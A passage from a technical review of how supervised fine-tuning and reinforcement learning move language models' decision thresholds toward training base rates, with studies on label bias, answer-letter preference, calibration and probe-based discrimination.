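Once q passes 0.8, cross-entropy pushes the model back to the base rate, while an accuracy reward keeps pushing it towards always answering "yes". The slope of the expected reward with respect to the model's score is 0.6q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 1 but stays positive.

Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the model in this example, this normalisation changes the strength of the push but not its direction. *TARS* (2026), which applies GRPO to image recognition, points out that the method does not explicitly account for how common each class is and can bias a model towards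 the frequent ones.

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that this happened in 69% of groups when they trained a Qwen model on GSM8K with four answers per question. It can also keep a model stuck giving one label. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.99 on every input, a group of eight answers is all "yes" 92% of the time, so the model rarely learns even from questions whose correct answer is "no".

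*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse. The researchers trained a language model to predict from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital. 22% of patients did, but after reinforcement learning without class balancing, the model predicted a return for only 6%. Its macro-F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of a class's predictions that are correct) for each class and averages the results, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. With equal numbers of training cases from each class, it rose to 0.652.

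Imbalance did not always cause a collapse. On a legal contracts task where the rarest of three classes made up 11% of the cases, Zhou and colleagues' model scored slightly higher without balancing (0.857) than with it (0.851). The model was already good at this task, scoring 0.817 before reinforcement learning. This fits the arithmetic of thresholds, because a model gains more from favouring the common answer when it is worse at telling the cases apart.

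### A collapse that a better answer could avoid

A model can also settle on the common answer even when it could learn to answer every case correctly. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI agents, analyses a small example in an appendix. In each round, the model sees one of two contexts, (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and chooses action 1 or action 2. Its reward is the first number for action 1 and the second for action 2. The first context, where action 1 is better, appears with probability ρ. The logit of each action is a weight times that action's number in the context, plus a bias.

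Chen and colleagues train this model with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes each sampled action more probable in proportion to its reward. If all the parameters start at zero, the bias for action 1 initially grows at rate 0.05(2ρ − 1), and the bias for action 2 falls at the same rate. When the contexts are equally common, both rates are zero, the expected biases stay at zero, and the model learns to follow the context.

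At ρ = 0.8, the model at first gets worse in the rarer context. The log-odds of the correct action there fall at a rate of 0.074, and the biases account for 0.060 of that. The two contexts differ by only 0.2 in each number, while the biases have their full effect in both. As in the linear networks, the model learns what the examples have in common before learning how they differ.

With unlimited training, the weights grow large enough for the model to choose correctly in both contexts. The biases approach 0.2 ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) and its negative, or ±0.28 at ρ = 0.8, rather than returning to zero, which leaves a lasting preference for action 1. The recovery can also take a very long time. In a simulation of 800,000 updates at ρ = 0.8, the biases were strong enough to override the rarer context.

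Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks a model's parameters, can prevent the recovery. With weight decay, models trained at ρ of 0.3 or below, or 0.7 or above, ended up strongly favouring one action in both contexts. Those trained at 0.4 or 0.6 did almost equally well on any mix of contexts. This model has only four parameters, so these cut-offs don't carry over to language models. But the example shows that gradient training can leave a model favouring the common answer for a long time, even when a better policy is available.

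### Calibration after supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy penalises a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant one, while a reward for accuracy treats both the same, so one would expect fine-tuning to produce better-calibrated models. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using 500 training examples per task. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The table gives accuracy first and calibration error second for the task of labelling prompts as safe or unsafe.

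| Model | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% / 16.2 | 83.7% / 3.5 | 87.8% / 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1% / 24.3 | 87.5% / 5.3 | 89.0% / 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% / 17.3 | 88.1% / 3.9 | 88.8% / 10.7 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy, but the models remained overconfident, and most of their confidence values stayed close to 1. Their calibration error fell mainly because they were right more often. The pattern was similar on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

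Besides having a different objective, the GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the supervised models answered immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues trace the overconfidence to this reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence stayed near 1. The probability of the final token reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer, rather than how likely the answer was to be right. Calibration error also doesn't show whether the proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" answers moved towards the label balance.

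### What oversampling changes

Practitioners often counter an imbalance by oversampling, which means repeating examples of the rarer class. If 20% of the cases are positive, showing each positive four times as often makes half of the training examples positive. An output bias then stops moving when the average prediction is 50%. The model still learns a base rate, but it is one the practitioner created. Multiplying the loss on each positive by four has the same effect on the average gradient.

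On balanced data, no constant answer does better than a coin toss, so the model can lower its loss below that level only by using the input. Zhou and colleagues balanced the classes during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But when balancing repeats positive examples, the copies add no new information about what positive cases look like. Researchers test whether balancing also improves the model's ability to tell the classes apart by varying the label mix in the fine-tuning data.

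If oversampling raises the share of positives from 20% to 50%, a model calibrated on the balanced data will overstate the log-odds of "yes" by ln 4 on every case when it is applied to data with the original balance.

### When training moves past the base rate

Training moves past the base rate once the model can connect individual inputs to their labels. How long this takes depends on the data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How do language models learn facts?* using invented biographies. Each person had attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, which a model could predict reliably only by remembering that person. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace and employer was. Their loss then levelled off at the best value possible without knowledge of individuals, before they later learned which facts belonged to whom.

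The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because a model has to see the same person several times to connect a name with a fact. While the loss stayed flat, the models developed the attention patterns (which control what earlier words a model uses) that link a name to its facts. When the researchers gave a new model the patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. With patterns from the first 1,000 steps, a new model learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model. By then, the models had begun to attend less to the name and more to words that indicated the type of fact, which was all they needed to predict how often each answer occurred overall.

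A model can also stop relying on the base rate for some questions while still relying on it for others. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with answers A to D. They sorted the questions by how well the model could answer them before fine-tuning. In the training data, the answers to familiar questions were evenly split among the four letters, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

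The fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter on new questions that were familiar, but its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. A second model, which saw all four letters equally often among its unfamiliar examples, approached 25% for each. So both models fell back on the label balance of the training examples they couldn't answer, rather than that of the whole training set. If most of a benchmark is too hard for a model, these two balances will be nearly the same, and fine-tuning may teach the model little more than the base rate.

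On unfamiliar questions, a model trained with reinforcement learning fell back on whichever response earned the most reward on average. Kang and colleagues let the model abstain, and gave it a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four letters then earns −1.75 on average. The model guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and abstained when it was 0.

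## Which answers do models prefer before fine-tuning?

Language models favor some answers even before fine-tuning. Researchers call this label bias when it happens regardless of the input. The logits of "yes" and "no" depend partly on how common the two words are in ordinary text and on how the prompt is worded, so label bias on a yes/no question amounts to a badly placed threshold. Pretraining doesn't ensure that the default threshold, a logit difference of zero, is the one that best separates a benchmark's positive cases from its negative ones. The further zero is from the best threshold, the more accuracy fine-tuning can add just by shifting the scores.

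### Label bias in prompted models

Early evidence came from few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the new question and leave the model's weights unchanged. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked whether a new one was positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

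Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. Majority-label bias makes the model favour the label that most of the examples carry. Recency bias makes it favour labels near the end of the prompt, and this can outweigh majority-label bias. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common-token bias makes it favour words that are frequent in the pretraining data. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

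Together, these biases usually produced a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave so many reviews a high probability of "positive" that the usual 50% cut-off caused frequent false positives. The best cut-off, 68%, would have given 94% accuracy.

To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a "content-free" input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate this input 50% likely to be positive, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration (in the sense of zeroing a scale), divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input and picks the label with the largest result. With two labels and this prompt, the correction raises the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%, which is the same as subtracting 0.48 from every score, so the AUROC doesn't change. With no examples in the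 prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a four-topic news dataset from 43.9% to 73.9%.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" is not neutral, and that using it to correct a model's bias could leave the model biased towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. They also identified domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the task. Given random English words, the model GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate". Given random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it put the probability of "hate" at 95%, although the two classes were nearly balanced. Fei and colleagues distinguish domain-label bias from vanilla-label bias, which comes from the label words themselves, and context-label bias, which comes from the examples and format of the prompt.

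One correction replaces the "N/A" input used in contextual calibration with 20 random strings of words from the benchmark's own texts. On three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, this correction raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. Neither larger models nor more examples in the prompt reliably removed the bias.

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in ten models on 279 tasks. One of their measures divides the spread of the per-class recalls by the accuracy. On a balanced two-class task, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and a model with equal recall on both classes scores 0. With two or fewer examples in the prompt, the Llama-2 models averaged 0.6 or more. For a model with 60% accuracy on such a task, a score of 0.6 would mean recalls of 96% and 24%. Eight examples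 reduced the average to about 0.4, and further examples helped little.

These experiments also qualify the finding on majority-label bias. On 197 two-label tasks with eight examples per prompt, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless the rarer label appeared only once or not at all.

Reif and Schwartz then fine-tuned two of the models with LoRA on 16 examples per task. Performance rose considerably, and recall became more even across classes. But a second measure, the distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split, increased. This measure weights all classes equally, so an unbalanced test set doesn't affect it.

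Reif and Schwartz also tried a correction that needs no training. It removes each example from the prompt in turn, records the model's probabilities for that example, and uses the averages to estimate and cancel the bias. With 8 or 16 examples, this came close to LoRA's performance and left less bias on both measures. On a two-label task, such a correction can only move the threshold between the labels, so much of LoRA's gain seems to have been possible without the model getting better at telling the labels apart. Reif and Schwartz did not measure AUROC, which would show whether LoRA itself improved that ability.

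### Answer letters

Label bias also appears when the labels have no meaning of their own, as with the letters in a multiple-choice test. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured this bias on MMLU. They use "base-rate probability" to mean the probability that a model gives each letter when there is no question to answer, so it is a property of the model rather than of the benchmark. To measure it, they presented four options that all read "choice" and averaged over every ordering of the letters. All five models they tested preferred "A".

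GPT-2 answered "A" almost every time on MMLU and scored 23.1%, which is how often "A" is correct, averaged over the subjects. "D" is correct 27.0% of the time, so GPT-2 would have scored higher by always answering "D", still without using the questions.

Moore and colleagues built a variant of MMLU called Nvr-X-MMLU to expose models' preferences for particular answer letters. It has four versions, each with one letter that is never the correct answer. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on any version. Random guessing still scores 25%. A model that always answers "A" gets about 33% on three versions but zero on Nvr-A, so it scores zero overall.

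| Model | MMLU | Nvr-A | Nvr-B | Nvr-C | Nvr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

All five models did worst when "A" was never correct. Mistral's score fell from 39.3% on MMLU to 27.3%, barely above chance, while Llama 3's fell by only 1.4 points.

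A low Nvr-X score can mean missing knowledge, a strong letter preference, or both. Moore and colleagues present the lowest accuracy as a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on test-taking strategy, but a strong preference for "A" can also make a model miss questions it could answer with better-placed thresholds. Mistral's accuracy ranged from 27% to 51% across versions of the benchmark with the same questions and options.

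Letter preferences remained when Moore and colleagues changed the question so that every option depended on the probability of the same word. The models scored the word "best" after "answer choice A is the", and likewise for the other letters. With this form, only Llama 3 beat chance on the lowest-scoring of the four versions. Moore and colleagues tested only small models, without worked examples in the prompt.

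In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct MMLU answer at "A" for every question, then at "B", and so on, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15.3 points with no examples in the prompt and 56.9 with five. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 and 2.2 points. Examples sometimes widened the gap for large models too, from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, to about 5 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The gap was often wider in languages other than English, reaching 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

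The favoured letter varies between models. According to *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided "D" rather than favouring "A". In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, Llama 3.3 favoured the second option and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from earlier studies that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

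Models can also build a preference into the tests they write. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions, and nearly all the models made "D" the correct answer too rarely. A model that avoids "D" would score higher on such a test without knowing more.

Rotating the options can cancel a letter preference. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the content. The researchers showed each question in four rotated orders and added up the log-probabilities for each option. Each option appeared once under every letter, so a fixed bonus for one letter added the same amount to all four totals. Adding log-probabilities requires the model's probabilities, which companies that host models rarely provide. As *GYROval* notes, evaluators who receive only text can still reorder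 the options and compare the answers.

### A model that always answers "YES"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of a misplaced threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that changed it from affirmative to negative or the reverse. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also accepted all 503 false conclusions in another set, which a program had generated by fixed rules.

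Yet the model's scores separated valid from invalid conclusions. The logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, had an AUROC of 0.887. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a threshold of zero gave the answer "YES" every time.

Villuri and colleagues corrected the threshold by fitting a single number. The problems used 30 logical structures, and each time they chose the threshold on 29 and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose to 81.0%, which is about the highest possible with these scores. Under the equal-variance model, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71 and a maximum accuracy of 80.4% on a balanced test. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0%.

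Setting the threshold at the median is a clear example of base-rate matching. It reduces the share of "YES" answers from 100% to 50% and raises accuracy by 31 points without changing the order of the cases.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. On 1,120 of the problems, the examples reduced the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples did reorder some cases. Letting the model reason at length gave 90.2% accuracy, which no threshold on the original margins could reach.

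Contextual calibration failed here, reaching only 55.9%. Its estimate of the offset varied by two standard deviations depending on which placeholder replaced the conclusion. The model's scores on these meaningless placeholders were a poor guide to its scores on real sentences.

The offset also explained most of the differences between prompts. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with various phrasings, pairs of answer words and answer orders. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was at chance when the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero. Before post-training, the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, whereas the 4B model had almost none.

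### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent knowledge

Villuri and colleagues also looked for information that doesn't reach the logits. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. On logical structures absent from its training data, the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin.

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with the probe distinguishes three situations:

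| Situation | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

"Miscalibrated" here means that the model's threshold is misplaced. A little fine-tuning could then raise accuracy, but if the model lacks the knowledge, fine-tuning would have to teach it the task.

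On the logic problems, the 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated. A small concealed part accounts for the 0.076 difference between its two AUROCs. In the 8B model, that difference was only 0.008.

In a second task, the prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue. The 0.6B model again answered "YES" to everything, although how much it knew varied with path length. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no knowledge to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer.

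Some failures do not fit the table. The 8B model scored 84.8% on the logic problems because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Classifying its answers by margin, with a fitted threshold, raised accuracy to 94.2%. When the prompt used arbitrary letters instead of meaningful answer words, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the answers, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards and no choice of threshold could fix it.

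The testbed is limited to synthetic problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Many of the false conclusions sound implausible on their own, and a probe that received no premises still reached 0.817. The best evidence that the 0.6B model used the premises comes from conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, where the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question may also not suit another. When the offsets of the two phrasings differed by two standard deviations, applying one phrasing's threshold to the other gave an accuracy of only 63% to 75%.

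### Claims, X-rays and reasoning steps

Misplaced thresholds also appear on more natural data. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had six models label 999 factual claims as SUPPORTS or REFUTES before any fine-tuning on the task. Balanced accuracy was between 54.1% and 58.6%, but the share of SUPPORTS answers ranged from 25.3% for Qwen2.5-14B to 87.9% for Mistral-7B.

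The reported rates imply that about 59% of the claims were true. With that mix, ordinary accuracy is about 49% for Qwen and 63% for Mistral, although their balanced accuracies differ by less than two points. A model that always answered SUPPORTS would score about 59%, so Qwen could gain about ten points from training that taught it only which label is more common.

*Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, on chest X-rays from a dataset that the model's developers had not used. When asked whether an X-ray was free of abnormal findings, the model always answered "no", so it missed every normal X-ray. Yet its probability of "yes" separated normal from abnormal X-rays with an AUROC of 0.921. The researchers used separate images to choose a new cut-off for "yes",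 lowering it from a probability of 50% to 0.5%. The model then recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones, which raised its balanced accuracy from 50% to 82%.

The prompt may have contributed to the bias, since it told the model to answer "no" if the evidence was indeterminate. For 11 of 13 findings, the cut-off that maximised balanced accuracy was below 50%. But the model was biased towards "yes" when asked about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. It answered "yes" for 99.4% of the X-rays that showed one and 89.2% of those that didn't.

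Models can show an equally extreme bias when most of the examples in a long prompt have the same label. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether individual reasoning steps were correct. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 labelled steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. On three of the five tasks, Llama-3.1-8B judged every new step correct. In multistep arithmetic, this gave it 80.5% accuracy because 80.5% of the steps were correct, but its balanced accuracy was 50%.

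The labelled steps did contain usable information. A separate prediction model given the same examples and Llama's internal representations of the text reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on the arithmetic task. But models don't always choose the majority label. On a word-sorting task where 82% of the examples were correct, Qwen3.5-9B rejected every new step and scored 15.7%.

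## Does fine-tuning improve discrimination or only move the threshold?

Fine-tuning can raise accuracy a great deal just by moving a badly placed threshold, as Zibaeirad and Vieira say happened with their vulnerability detectors. But a model could also use the correct labels in the training examples to learn to tell the classes apart. Researchers who measured discrimination before and after fine-tuning have seen it rise, fall and stay flat, sometimes within a single study.

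### Retinal photographs

FOCUS has the broadest set of before-and-after comparisons. Restrepo and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each combination of six models, two training datasets and three questions: whether the eye showed any diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy serious enough for a referral, or glaucoma. They tested each of the 36 adapters on held-out photographs from the dataset it was trained on and on every other dataset with labels for the same question. This gave 228 evaluations, each compared with the untuned model on the same photographs. The table shows the average changes with 95% intervals.

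| Measure | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.033 (0.003 to 0.076) | +0.012 (0.005 to 0.021) |
| Calibration error | −0.040 (−0.085 to −0.008) | −0.018 (−0.026 to −0.009) |
| AUROC | +0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) | +0.002 (−0.002 to 0.006) |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's probability of disease and the share of photographs that showed disease. The intervals for AUROC are narrow, so an average improvement of more than about 0.01 is unlikely.

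One of the two training datasets consists of photographs taken with a mobile device. On these, the untuned models had an average AUROC of about 0.65, while a linear classifier trained on the features of MedSigLIP, a medical image model, reached 0.87. The models therefore had room to improve, but averaged over both training datasets, fine-tuning closed almost none of the gap between them and this kind of classifier.

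Some models could also have lowered their calibration error a lot without ranking the pictures any better. On the mobile pictures, Gemma-3-27B had a calibration error of 0.59 before fine-tuning, while one of the benchmark's classifiers had an error of only 0.29 even though it could not tell the pictures apart at all (AUROC 0.50).

A supplementary experiment gave a different result. Restrepo and colleagues used the other Brazilian dataset to train a single adapter on all three questions together, for both Gemma-3-27B and its medical variant, MedGemma-27B. AUROC on held-out photographs from that dataset rose with all seven LoRA settings they tried, by 0.052 to 0.096 for Gemma and by 0.008 to 0.025 for MedGemma. Gemma started at about 0.88 and MedGemma at about 0.95, and with the standard settings both ended near 0.97. On other datasets, MedGemma gained between 0.014 and 0.033, while Gemma's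 results ranged from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.062.

These runs cover two models and one training dataset, and have no confidence intervals. Still, with the standard settings, Gemma's AUROC rose by more than twenty times the average gain in the main experiment. An adapter trained on three questions presumably saw about three times as many examples as one trained on a single question, and the adapters in the main experiment trained on their data only once. AUROC may have stayed flat there partly because those adapters had so little training.

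### When to speak and when to stay silent

If fine-tuning moves the threshold towards the label balance of the training data, changing that balance should move the threshold too. Mendi and Bent (2026) tested this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer at once or reason first. The model reads a conversation between several people and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Speaking is the correct choice about 13% of the time.

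Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model in its reasoning mode on three mixes of examples. They applied the loss only to the final decision, so the training did not directly target the reasoning.

| "Speak" examples in training | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.536 | 0.637 |
| 13% | 0.455 | – |
| 38% | 0.372 | – |
| 50% | 0.357 | 0.66 |

Mendi and Bent conclude that the fine-tuned models ranked the moments about as well as before but spoke too readily. Oversampling should do something like this, with the 50% mix raising the log-odds of "speak" by ln(0.87/0.13), or 1.90, and the 38% mix raising them by 1.41. The same happened with another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.26 during training on data in which 52% of the examples were "speak".

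The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker. The 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.66 runs from 0.58 to 0.74, which is consistent with a moderate loss or a substantial gain. Macro-F1 also fell by 0.08 with the 13% mix, whose balance matched the test, so a mismatch in base rates can't explain that part of the decline. Some of it may be noise, because the error rates that Mendi and Bent report imply that only 38 of the 400 test moments called for speaking.

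The training data also gave the model little chance to improve. Mendi and Bent kept only reasoning that had already led the model to the right decision, because they didn't want to train it on explanations written to fit a known answer. The untuned model missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, and none of the training examples corrected such a mistake. A flat AUROC is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a full set of labels.

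In another experiment, Mendi and Bent did train on such labels. They fine-tuned the same model to give the correct decision without reasoning first. The next table is calculated from their error rates. Its last two rows show the results before and after this training when the model reasoned first.

| Model | Recall, "speak" | Recall, "silent" | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
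| Untuned, direct | 97% | 1% | 49% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, direct | 92% | 72% | 82% | 74% |
| Untuned, reasoning | 42% | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning | 76% | 38% | 57% | 41% |

In direct mode, balanced accuracy rose by 33 points after fine-tuning. Under the equal-variance model, the new recalls correspond to a d' of 2.0 and an AUROC of 0.92. Moving the threshold could account for the whole gain only if the untuned model already ranked the moments that well. This is possible, since the small model that Villuri and colleagues studied had an AUROC of 0.887 even though it answered "YES" to everything. Mendi and Bent give no AUROC for direct mode, so this can't be checked directly. But the untuned model's AUROC was only 0.637 when it reasoned, so it seems unlikely to have had an AUROC of 0.92 in direct mode.

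Accuracy would have been a poor measure of this improvement, because a model that always stayed silent would score about 90% on this test, compared with 74% for the fine-tuned model.

When the model reasoned first, fine-tuning left its balanced accuracy about the same but made it speak far more often. The training thus seems to have mainly moved the threshold in this mode, while improving discrimination in the other.

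Reinforcement learning in the reasoning mode didn't help either. Rewarding correct decisions left AUROC at 0.640, almost exactly where it started. In about 15 of 16 groups, all the model's sampled answers earned the same reward, the problem Nie and colleagues found on GSM8K. Larger groups and a higher temperature reduced this to about 3 in 16, but performance on held-out conversations did not rise above its earlier level. In one run, Mendi and Bent added a penalty for missed chances to speak. The model then missed only 16% of them, but it also spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

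### Confidence in one's own answers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found clearer evidence of better discrimination. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and state a numerical confidence in it. As in Cacioli's experiment, a case counts as positive if the model's answer is right. Before training, both models were overconfident, and most of their stated confidences were close to 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95.

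To create training targets, the researchers sampled several of the model's answers to each question and calculated how often it gave its most common answer. They set the target confidence to the model's accuracy at that level of agreement, plus a little random noise. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini on held-out questions from the datasets used in training.

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
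|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Base-rate matching could explain the calibration results alone. If the model had learned only its average accuracy on GSM8K and stated that figure every time, nearly all of its 0.75 calibration error would have disappeared. But its AUROC would then have been 0.5, and the measured AUROC rose to 0.76.

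An AUROC for a model's own correctness can also rise because the model's answers change, as they did when Cacioli raised the temperature. That is unlikely to explain the rise here, because accuracy hardly changed (+0.01, with an interval that included zero).

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to state the level of agreement without converting it to accuracy. The AUROC was about the same, but the calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40. The models therefore seem to have learned to rank their answers from how the training targets differed between questions, while the conversion to accuracy gave them the right overall level of confidence.

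The ranking in the targets came from the models' own repeated answers, so the models did not need to learn any new facts. Training taught them to report in one attempt what had previously taken several samples to discover. A higher AUROC can therefore mean that a model makes better use of information it already has.

As in *Why2Speak*, the improvement depended on the form of the task. Training models to state their confidence did not make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on these comparisons did not improve stated confidence. Training on both tasks together improved both for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, it improved stated confidence, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

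### Authorship and negation

Laubrock found that post-training can improve discrimination on one task and damage it on another. He compared the answers of models from six families with the output of linear probes trained on their internal activations. He measured discrimination with d', calculated from the AUROC, so a negative value means the model ranks the cases backwards.

One task was to say whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two classes well, with a median d' of 1.35 on the chats and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' answers separated them much less well. Post-training lowered the answers' d' in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the average change ran from −0.56 to −0.11. Individual results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and d' fell with all three of Laubrock's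 wordings in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

Some models ranked the texts backwards. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper articles, which means it tended to give the human articles higher scores for "AI" than the AI articles. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold can't cause a negative d'.

Post-training had the opposite effect when models had to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. In every base model, the probe reached a d' of 4.54, the highest Laubrock could measure with his 748 pairs of statements.

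| Model | d' of answers before post-training | d' of answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus called almost every statement false. Changing the threshold could not have fixed Apertus, because it ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements also ranked negated statements backwards in both models. Laubrock suggests that the models were responding to whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the "not", but he didn't check this statement by statement. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, corrected most of the problem in OLMo 2 and all of it in Apertus.

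The difference between the two tasks may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. His search relied on fixed word patterns and could have missed some requests.

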